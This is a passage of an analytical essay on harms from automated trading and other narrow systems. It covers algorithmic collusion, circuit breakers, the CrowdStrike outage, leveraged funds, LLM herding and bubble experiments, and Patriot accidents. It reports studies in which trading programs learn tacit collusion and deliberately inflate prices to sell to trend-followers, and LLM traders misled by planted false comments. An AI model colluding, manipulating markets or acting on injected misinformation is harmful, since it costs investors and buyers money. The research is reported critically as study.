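Both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In the simulated market described in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), collusion appeared at low and high levels of noise, but not in between. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to reality because programs, unlike human volunteers, can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But even if the programs behave the same way in both, the simulated market leaves out most of what happens in a real one.

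The simulations also gave every trader the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues said this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and described their work as a proof of concept. They conceded that a better algorithm could disrupt the second kind of collusion, but thought traders would avoid upgrading because rivals would copy the upgrade and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems doubtful, since trading firms have spent years racing to be faster than each other even though they knew their rivals would catch up.

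### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learning traders react to what has just happened. In newer work by the same three researchers, the programs also have a planning module to predict how their trades will change later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that includes investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. Portfolio insurers followed a rule of this kind in 1987.

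After good news, the planning programs buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. Trend-following investors keep buying, and the programs sell to them at the inflated price. Goldstein's slides for the same talk call the result a "crash-like reversal". The programs can also do this in the other direction by first pushing the price too low.

Coordinating on a price bubble is harder than keeping prices high. Once the bubble is large, each program would do better by selling before the others. And if no bubble forms, the others have little chance to punish a program that stopped cooperating. When there was a lot of trend-following money to exploit, the planning programs still learned rules, built from several price triggers, that overcame both problems without communication. According to Goldstein, the simpler reactive programs did not produce this pattern.

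These planning traders are still narrow, since they can only trade. But they choose actions for their later effects, so they are a poor example of harm by systems without goals. They belong between the simple programs and the LLM agents. The programs of 2010 caused a crash without planning, but planning seems to be what turns an accidental price swing into a repeatable way of taking other investors' money.

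### Whether seeking profit is already a goal

Someone could object that even the simplest of these programs has a goal, which is profit. In the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) warns that a program will target whatever measure its reward specifies. If that measure is the firm's return, the program may benefit the firm but harm the public. On this view, collusion is an ordinary case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

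The claim that these programs have goals is right if a goal is just an objective function. It is much less convincing if having a goal means finding another route to an outcome when the usual one is blocked. A Q-learning program has no entry in its table for "keep prices high" or "cooperate with the other seller". When Calvano and colleagues blocked a program's usual route to profit by giving it a new partner, it kept charging prices that had worked with the old one until enough bad results had changed its table. It did eventually find another route, so it differs in degree from a system with a goal in this stronger sense.

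Over-cautious trading programs are the clearest case of harm without a goal, because the harm comes from each program's failure to find a more profitable strategy. A program that was better at making a profit would do less damage, at least until its rivals learned to punish it.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. The word implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, and Brown asks how there can be either when nobody agreed or intended anything. The objection to the word is fair, but using a different one would not reduce the harm to buyers who pay too much.

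Clark and Ershov say that a firm which adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, even if prices rose as a result. By 2023, American tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits over RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents, but the plaintiffs alleged that landlords used it to coordinate. Regulators could instead test the programs directly, which they can't do with a human manager. They would need to be careful, because a program that lowers its price and then raises it again can look as if it is retaliating against a competitor when it isn't.

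The people who buy these programs may intend the harm even though the programs have no intentions. Software companies advertise higher profits, and Clark and Ershov found that the gains at German petrol stations were in line with what such companies claim in other industries. A manager who installed the software in 2017 could reasonably have expected it to predict demand better. A manager who installs it now, knowing that margins rose only where competitors had it too, can foresee the harm and may be counting on it.

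## Whether the damage stays contained

A market crash or a software failure can cost billions in an hour, while overpriced petrol costs a driver a few euros a tank. The effect of a crash or failure on the wider economy depends on what stops it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary institutions to contain such accidents. Financial markets are a good test of that claim because American exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988 and have used them.

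### How the brakes work

Before an order reaches the market, the broker's software runs pre-trade risk checks, which compare the order with preset limits on its size, its price and the total amount the firm may have at risk. If the firm may have $50 million at risk and already has $48 million, the software rejects an order for another $5 million. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* counts such controls among recent improvements to American share trading. Brokers adopted them under the SEC's Market Access Rule, which Knight broke.

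A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Staff can press it, or software can trigger it when losses pass a limit. It doesn't undo trades, so if Knight had used one after ten minutes, the firm would still have owned the shares it had bought by then, though far fewer than it ended up with.

Risk checks and kill switches each cover only one firm, so they protect well against accidents like Knight's but poorly against crashes like the one in 2010. In 2010, Waddell & Reed could afford its sale, and the small orders its program sent would probably have passed any reasonable check.

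Exchanges therefore also limit how fast the price of each share can move. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the American system, "limit up-limit down", which began in 2013. It bars trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company the band is usually 5 per cent either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under these limits, Accenture's shares could not have dropped to one cent during the flash crash. An earlier version, introduced in June 2010, paused trading in a share only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause.

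Market-wide circuit breakers halt all trading at once. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, unless the fall comes after 3:25 p.m. A 20 per cent fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Before 2013 the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which the flash crash didn't reach.

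### When they worked

Share prices that crashed on 6 May 2010 recovered within half an hour, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. The damage was contained, though luck may have helped, since the share market had few safeguards of its own.

The market-wide breakers had their first serious test under the current rules in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic set them off four times in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by exchanges and large trading firms, found that exchanges halted all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, and that price swings shrank soon after trading resumed. The futures exchange in Chicago was slower because its staff halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts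 in that time.

The group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run or profit from the markets they were judging, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. But *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade association, also found that trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased afterwards.

On three of the four days, the S&P 500 still closed down more than 7 per cent, the level that had triggered the halt. On 16 March it reached that level one second after the market opened and closed down 12 per cent. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a 15-minute pause could not change that. Circuit breakers help when prices fall because buyers are briefly missing, but they can only delay a fall when investors have good reason to sell.

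### When the brakes made things worse

On Monday 24 August 2015, the American safeguards interfered with each other. Share prices were falling sharply before the market opened. The New York Stock Exchange relied partly on people to set opening prices on volatile days, so many shares opened late. By 9:35, five minutes into the session, only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there had started trading, according to an SEC staff study reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

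This was a problem for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share. Market makers value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares held by these funds did not start trading when the market opened. The SEC staff found that the number of fund shares on offer near the best prices was more than 90 per cent lower than usual. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, attributes the pauses in these funds to a surge in trading combined with a loss of liquidity.

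The price limits then set off 1,278 pauses in one day. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) cites an average of about 29 a day. More than 1,000 of the pauses were in 327 funds and similar products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. Each pause probably made related funds harder to value, because it removed a price that traders could use.

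Meanwhile the market-wide breaker, which tracks the S&P 500 index, never tripped because the index was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. If shares making up half of an index are stuck at old prices while the rest fall 8 per cent, the index falls only 4 per cent. That morning the official index fell at most 5.2 per cent, while the index fund SPY fell 7.8 per cent. A breaker that used SPY's price would have halted the market.

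The disorder was brief. SPY had regained its opening price by 9:40, though it closed 4.2 per cent down. Regulators and exchanges then fixed some of the faults. In 2016 they changed how the price band is set for a share that has no opening trade. A further change, published in the Federal Register (2017), keeps a share paused until its main exchange has reopened it. The SEC's consultants found fewer pauses after the 2016 change, but more cases in which the best available price stayed outside the permitted band for at least five minutes, so nobody could trade at it.

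China's experience was worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) reports that the breaker closed the market on Monday 4 January, its first day in use, and again on Thursday, half an hour into trading. The regulator suspended it that evening. A spokesman said its negative effect had "outweighed its positive effect", but denied it was the main reason for the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

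The usual explanation is the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 per cent and an investor needs cash today. If the market falls one more point, the investor will be unable to sell until tomorrow, so it makes sense to sell now. When many people reason this way, their selling causes the halt they feared. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in a mathematical model that price swings grow sharply as a market approaches its threshold, and found support for this in trading data. China's thresholds were only two points apart, so investors who had just been through the 15-minute halt knew that a full closure was close. The thresholds were also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that the breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer.

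Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to speculation. But *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that American traders in March 2020 held back just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The design of the breaker probably matters a great deal, since the American thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart.

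The Chinese circuit breaker was a narrow automated system with no goal. It followed one rule, could halt trading across an entire national market, and may well have deepened a fall its designers meant it to prevent. But regulators removed it after four days of trading, and BOFIT found it hard to identify any link between the slump and the real economy.

### Funds that must sell when prices fall

Circuit breakers do not change the rules that make programs sell. Leveraged funds, which promise investors a multiple of each day's return on a share or an index, follow one such rule. If the index rises 1 per cent, a fund with a multiple of 2 should rise 2 per cent.

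Let *A* be the fund's assets, *L* its multiple and *r* the day's return, and suppose the fund starts the day with the right exposure, *LA*. By the end of the day the exposure has changed with the market to *LA*(1 + *r*). The fund's assets have changed by *L* times as much, to *A*(1 + *Lr*), so tomorrow it needs an exposure of *LA*(1 + *Lr*). The difference is what it has to trade:

trade = *LA*(1 + *Lr*) − *LA*(1 + *r*) = *A* × *L* × (*L* − 1) × *r*

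A fund with $10 billion and a multiple of 2 must sell $1 billion after a fall of 5 per cent, since 10 × 2 × 1 × (−0.05) = −1. It would have to buy $1 billion after a rise of the same size.

Inverse funds, which gain when the market falls, have a negative multiple, but under the formula they still sell when ordinary leveraged funds sell.

| Daily multiple (*L*) | *L* × (*L* − 1) | Trade by a $10 billion fund after a 5 per cent fall |
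|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fund) | 0 | None |
| 2 | 2 | Sells $1 billion |
| 3 | 6 | Sells $3 billion |
| −1 (inverse) | 2 | Sells $1 billion |
| −2 (inverse) | 6 | Sells $3 billion |

The selling can also push the price down further. The $10 billion fund with a multiple of 2 sells $200 million for each 1 per cent fall. If each $200 million of selling lowers the price by another 0.25 per cent, an initial fall of 5 per cent ends up as 5 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 6.7 per cent. If it lowered the price by a full 1 per cent, each round of selling would trigger another of the same size, and the price would keep falling. As with portfolio insurance in 1987, other traders can anticipate the selling and sell first.

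South Korea became a test of this on 27 May 2026, when 14 leveraged funds, each tied to either Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix, began trading along with two inverse funds. AMRO, an economic research organisation for East and South-East Asia, reports that on peak days trading in these products reached about 40 per cent of the turnover of the KOSPI, the Korean share index. Their assets were worth less than 1 per cent of the two companies. But the two companies made up more than half of the Korean market's value, according to a Bank of Korea warning reported in The Star's *BoK warns of risks from single-stock leveraged ETFs* (2026), so anything that moved their shares moved the index. The Standard's *What are leveraged ETFs and how are they driving the AI rally* reports that a measure of expected swings in the KOSPI rose from about 29 at the end of 2025 to a record of almost 98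 on 29 June.

Regulators had allowed the funds partly because Koreans were already buying similar ones in Hong Kong. Seven weeks after the launch, regulators stopped new listings, banned advertising and announced that the deposit required of investors would rise from 10 million won to 30 million, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). In the formula, these measures hold down *A* but don't change the other terms. AMRO suggests also spreading the funds' trades over a longer period, so that they don't all arrive near the close.

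The turbulence continued after the curbs. On 6 November the KOSPI fell more than 8 per cent within minutes of opening, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The newspaper attributed the fall to a slump in American technology shares. This is a simpler explanation than trading by funds that buy and sell mostly at the close, since the market crashed at the open.

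The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published that month, treated the Korean episode as evidence that rebalancing by leveraged funds can amplify falls in share prices, but noted that the effects on other markets had been limited. AMRO is more cautious about the amplification, because investors in these funds often add money after a fall, which offsets some of the selling. So the funds probably made a volatile market worse, but they weren't the main reason it fell.

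### A failure with nothing to halt it

Outside markets, a fault can spread through thousands of organisations before anyone has the authority or the means to stop it. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update for software that watches Windows computers for attacks. The update used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had passed the update because they contained a mistake too.

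CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the update did not repair the crashed computers. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete a file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its customers' Windows computers were back online.

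Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its costs at $500 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That is a very large loss from one faulty file, and the estimate leaves out smaller firms and other countries. But it equals only about 0.02 per cent of what the American economy produced that year.

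Software companies do have something like a circuit breaker. They can send an update to a small share of computers first and wait. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the machines it crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000. It adopted staged releases afterwards. But waiting is risky when the update closes a security hole, because attackers can study the update to find the weakness and use it against anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites CrowdStrike as an example of a repair that itself caused disruption, and warns that AI is now finding many more flaws that firms need to repair quickly. Breeden asks whether banks should be able to take over each other's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have planned to do since 2022, or rebuild their main systems from scratch.

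The Bank of England's committee made a similar point in November 2026 about recent failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft, which disrupted many firms at once. A bank can have excellent controls on its own programs and still stop working because a supplier's software fails.

### Markets without a central switch

Circuit breakers need an exchange that can stop trading and a reliable price to trigger the halt. Many assets have neither. Dealers trade most corporate bonds by negotiating with each other and with their customers, so no single exchange can halt trading. Because some bonds don't trade for days, their last recorded price may be badly out of date, as it was for half of the S&P 500 on that morning in 2015.

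In June 2026, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that AI could bring fast automated trading to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches "may be less effective". He was describing a hypothetical bad scenario. Something partly similar happened in Britain in September 2022, when falling government bond prices forced pension funds that had invested with borrowed money to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further. People made those sales, and the market had no circuit breaker. The selling eased only after the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds.

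At the same conference as Adrian, Breeden asked whether markets will need safeguards "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden was talking about AI agents, which are more general than the programs behind past crashes, but Korea already has a simple safeguard of this kind for ordinary programs. When futures on its main index stay down at least 5 per cent for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes but lets people keep trading. It did this on two consecutive trading days in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

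Machines do much of the buying, as the pauses of 2010 showed, so a switch that stops only machines would leave people able to sell but with fewer buyers. A switch that stops everyone avoids this problem but gives people a reason to sell before it is triggered, as may have happened in China. An AI kill switch is therefore easiest to justify for a model that is plainly malfunctioning, and harder to justify for many working models that happen to be selling at the same time. Regulators would also need to know within seconds which orders came from which models.

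### Lasting damage

No purely automated failure is known to have done lasting damage to a whole economy. Knight's accident ruined one firm. Prices recovered within the hour in May 2010 and August 2015, and CrowdStrike's customers were mostly working again within a week. Even the crash of 1987, which was much larger and only partly mechanical, did not cause an American recession. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits this record well.

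The record is biased, though, because big crises nearly always involve human decisions. Looking only at "purely automated" crises excludes most of the events in which automation might have done serious harm by worsening another problem. The more realistic danger is a mechanical sell-off when banks and funds are already weak. The Bank of England's committee warned of this in 2026, saying that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead large investors to sell in other markets, including government debt. None of the automated failures so far has coincided with a banking crisis, so they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would hold in one.

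Containment has also relied heavily on people. Regulators withdrew the Chinese breaker, and technicians repaired the crashed computers one at a time. They could do this because the damage was visible and wasn't getting worse while they worked. Slow harm is harder to notice and react to. If pricing programs raise petrol margins by a few cents a litre and keep them there, no price moves fast enough to trip a breaker, and drivers can pay the extra for years.

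## Whether more capable trading agents reduce or increase the danger

Knight's router kept trading because it could not detect that its customers' orders were already filled. The over-cautious programs in the simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji did harm because they never corrected an unlucky estimate. More capable systems should cause less harm through errors like these. But portfolio insurance was a sensible rule for one fund and became dangerous only when many funds followed it. Greater capability may not prevent that kind of harm, and could make it worse if the systems all adopt the same strategy.

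Researchers have tested both explanations on LLM agents. LLM agents are again only a comparison case, so the experiments are mainly evidence about how the danger might change as trading systems improve.

### Why correlation matters

Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate the value of a share and trade on that estimate, and each agent's error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out. If the agents tend to make the same mistake, the errors add up. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this:

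variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Here *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² is the variance of each agent's error, and *ρ* is the average correlation between pairs of agents. For independent agents *ρ* is 0, so the variance is 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance to 0.0009 + 0.1 = 0.1009 and the standard deviation to about 0.32, ten times as much. These 1,000 agents cancel each other's errors about as well as ten independent agents would. Adding more agents shrinks only the first term, so a million agents with the same correlation would still have a standard deviation of about 0.32.

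### Simple learners against a language model

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put Q-learning programs and a language model in the same situation. Thirty investors in a fund each choose whether to withdraw 1 now or stay for a later return, and another 20 always stay. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, so each withdrawal leaves less for the others. If staying earns 1.20 when nobody withdraws, it earns only about 0.79 when the other 29 all withdraw. Each investor should therefore stay if the others stay and withdraw if they withdraw, as in a bank run.

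In the basic version, both kinds of agent left weak funds and stayed in strong ones. The researchers then made the later return risky while keeping its average the same, so the fund would pay either a fixed amount or nothing. The language model, DeepSeek's R1, made almost the same choices as before, but the Q-learning programs withdrew far too often, even from funds where staying was better whatever the others did.

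They made the same mistake as the over-cautious traders in the simulation by Dou and colleagues. After a run of losses, a program usually withdrew. Because it rarely tried staying again, its estimate of the return from staying remained too low. R1 avoided this error by calculating the average return.

This is good evidence that limited capability causes some needless selling and that more capable agents can avoid it. However, the comparison favours the language model, because its prompt included the payoff formula, which the Q-learning programs had to discover by trial and error.

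In the same experiment, identical systems did not always behave identically. For funds of middling strength, the Q-learning programs all switched from leaving to staying at the same point, but copies of R1 split, even though they had received the same prompt and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to zero. Some copies predicted that the others would stay, while others planned for the worst case. They followed the same rule only when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, because the prompt then gave them a shared way to predict one another.

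### A herding experiment with professionals and models

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run on 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models instead of people.

Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. In one version, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own hints. In the other, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying earlier traders can be more profitable than following the hint.

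Hansen and Lee counted a choice as rational if the trader would buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one. In the first version, the models did this 61 per cent of the time and the professionals 46 per cent. In the second, the models did it 97 per cent of the time and the professionals 51 per cent. The models rarely ignored their hints, and when they did, they traded against the crowd.

But the models avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the hint alone. One agent with a bad hint saw a price of 15.52, calculated that the asset was worth 30 on average, and bought. It ignored why earlier traders had pushed the price down, and the asset was worth only about 7 by the experiment's formula.

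Herding would have been profitable in more than a third of the decisions in the second version, but the models missed these opportunities. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, they herded in 47 per cent of decisions and raised their expected payoff from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms would have an obvious reason to give their agents similar instructions, so the low rate of herding may not last once firms start tuning these models for profit.

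The four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and one test suggests that newer models make fewer simple mistakes. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colors, using red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was largely unaffected. But *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports that irrelevant cues changed the investment advice of models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, even when their probability estimates were sound. If many investors use the same model, one misleading cue could push them all the same way.

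### Abler models that respond alike

Ross and colleagues tested the sameness explanation more directly. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched between each pair of models.

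The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, with capability measured by general benchmarks rather than trading skill. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging any number of such models would still leave about half of one model's unexplained variance, so buying models from different companies may provide less diversity than it seems to.

The evidence for the link with capability is fairly limited. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. A weak model that answers erratically will also correlate poorly with every other model, so some of the increase in correlation may come from more capable models answering more consistently rather than sharing more mistakes.

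Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of language models increased, the price followed the true value more closely. Correlated trading did no harm here because the models were mostly right.

The result reversed when every agent read eight comments each round claiming that its information overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 per cent. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, whereas all three had always done so when the comments were neutral.

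This was a severe test because all eight comments agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower value. A model that follows instructions well might do worse because of those instructions. The experiment shows that shared false information can make helpful traders harmful, but three models are too few to show that the harm grows with capability.

### Herding and correlated behaviour are different

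Hansen and Lee found that language models follow the crowd less than people do, while Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behave more alike. Both can be true, because herding means ignoring your own information to copy others, and agents can behave alike without copying each other. If 1,000 agents read the same false report and each sells without looking at what the others are doing, they will all sell at once even though none of them is herding.

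In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each agent had its own hint, so agents that relied on their hints often made different trades. In the market with false comments, every agent had read the same text. Traders who rely on their own information steady a market only when that information comes from different sources. Hiding other traders' orders might reduce herding, but it would not protect against a false news report. Herding and reacting to the same false report are both different from collusion.

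### Bubbles in a market of forecasters

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in a market where forecasts tend to fulfil themselves. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. Each period, the asset pays 3 and money in the bank earns 5 per cent, so the asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The market price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103 ÷ 1.05, or about 98. Agents earn more for accurate forecasts, so an agent that keeps forecasting 60 during a bubble earns nothing.

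When people played this game in an earlier study, five of six groups produced bubbles. When all the traders in a market were copies of a single language model, five models produced bubbles in at least some runs. Seven others never did but made inaccurate or biased forecasts, and three settled on or very near 60.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models are the most dangerous, because weaker models can't project an accelerating trend and very capable ones work out what the asset is worth. They also found that Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized Chinese model, produced bubbles only with its reasoning mode on, so in this case added capability caused the problem. One exception to the pattern was OpenAI's o3, which was among the stronger models but formed a bubble in every run. When the researchers asked, the three models that settled near 60 showed some knowledge of the original experiment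 or its result, which may have helped them.

Using different models did not make these markets stable. Copies of the best-behaved models kept the price near 60, but a market of six different models produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the six did so on their own. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm periods. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the mixture's instability, and a single run of the mixture could easily have been misleading.

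The more capable models joined the bubbles because they adapted their forecasts, and the one that earned more was worse for the market. Saxena and colleagues placed one capable model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Google's Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, then switched to predicting what the other agents would forecast. It earned about 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60 but changed its forecasts more cautiously. It earned only 320, and bubbles took longer to form.

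This is probably the strongest evidence here against the hope that more capable agents will calm markets. An agent that knows an asset is overpriced may still do better by following the bubble than by resisting it, as some human speculators do. But a real market has far more participants than six forecasters, and it also has investors who can bet against an inflated price.

### Automated wealth management and its remedies

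The danger may also come from simple rules underneath a capable model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI services that manage savings for many clients. The simulated agents follow rules, but Kohli based the correlation between their opinions on measurements of real language models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues. Some agents sell automatically when markets become volatile, and some halve a client's investments after a 15 per cent loss. Each rule protects the client, much as portfolio insurance protected a pension fund.

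Kohli found that when the agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their own trades pushed it down by about 1.4 per cent over five days in the worst 1 per cent of cases. That was roughly one and a half to two times the fall caused by older automated advisers that held the same opinions but checked each account once a month. The number of companies supplying the AI models made almost no difference, because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the automatic selling rules moved money out of shares.

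| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten AI suppliers of equal size | No clear change |
| Much more personalised advice | Up 6 per cent |
| Large random variations in each agent's opinions | Up 12 per cent |
| Spreading trades over five days | Down 24 per cent |
| Capping the agents' trading when it becomes heavy | Down 35 per cent |
| Giving agents different risk rules | Down 52 per cent |
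| Slower trades, a cap and different risk rules together | Down 63 per cent |

When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with trading agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. Slower trades, a trading cap and varied risk rules together cut this to 2.5 points. The combination had no measurable cost to clients. A trading cap is also less drastic than the kill switches regulators have discussed, because it slows the agents without stopping them.

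Having several suppliers did help when only one of them made a mistake. False bad news that reached only the largest supplier, which served 80 per cent of agents, pushed the market down by about 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when it reached only one of ten equal suppliers. When the false news reached every supplier, the number of suppliers hardly mattered. This agrees with Ross and colleagues' claim that different brands offer little protection against false information they all receive.

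These results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, because there is little data on how such services trade. The model also leaves out investors who deliberately bet against the agents, and their bets might soften a fall or make it worse. Still, replacing the language model with a better one would not remove an automatic rule to sell, so greater capability would do little to reduce this danger unless someone also changed the rule.

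### How firms use AI agents now

Large trading firms mostly use AI agents for research and routine work. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some investment teams at Citadel, an American hedge fund, have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently. But Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge their ideas, not to have it come up with investment theses by itself. Its interim technology chief said the firm strictly controls where its agents can operate.

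Automation goes further in carrying out trades. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), a senior manager at the investment firm Acadian discusses AI-driven execution with human oversight. The traders in St. Clair's report also expected the value of human relationships to keep people in trading jobs for a while. Fully autonomous trading by language models exists on a small scale. Saxena and colleagues cite a test, described in October 2025, in which a group called Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade in real markets.

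Having a person approve each trade does not prevent correlated behaviour if many people take the same advice. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62 per cent of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. In September, one company had about 80 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, and its customers could all sell at the same time even if each approved their own trades.

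The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is studying this risk with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Their *Project Logos* (2026), still under way in June 2026, will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with managers built on language models in the same simulated market, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Anand and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their language model decided only once whether to stay or leave, whereas Project Logos will follow how its managers invest over time.

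## What accidents with automated weapons show

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, noted that many diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons saw human control, especially over the decision to fire, as the remedy for the weapons' dangers. It argued from recent battlefield experience that controlling only the decision to fire would not protect civilians adequately. Inquiries into older accidents test this more closely, because they compare what the machines recorded with what their operators believed and did.

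### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery's computer sorts the objects on its radar into classes such as aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode the battery fires unless someone stops it, while in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when hitting the wrong object would have mattered little. Patriot operates lower down, among ordinary aircraft, and its rules worked badly for ambiguous objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the Gulf War of 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each shot. In Hawley's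 view, the Army came out of that war far too confident in it.

In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot missile batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that over 30 days the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and that none of the nine caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

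With that ratio, even a very accurate system was dangerous. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, a rate few tests would reveal. But because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the engagements. If the batteries had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 per cent.

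### The British Tornado

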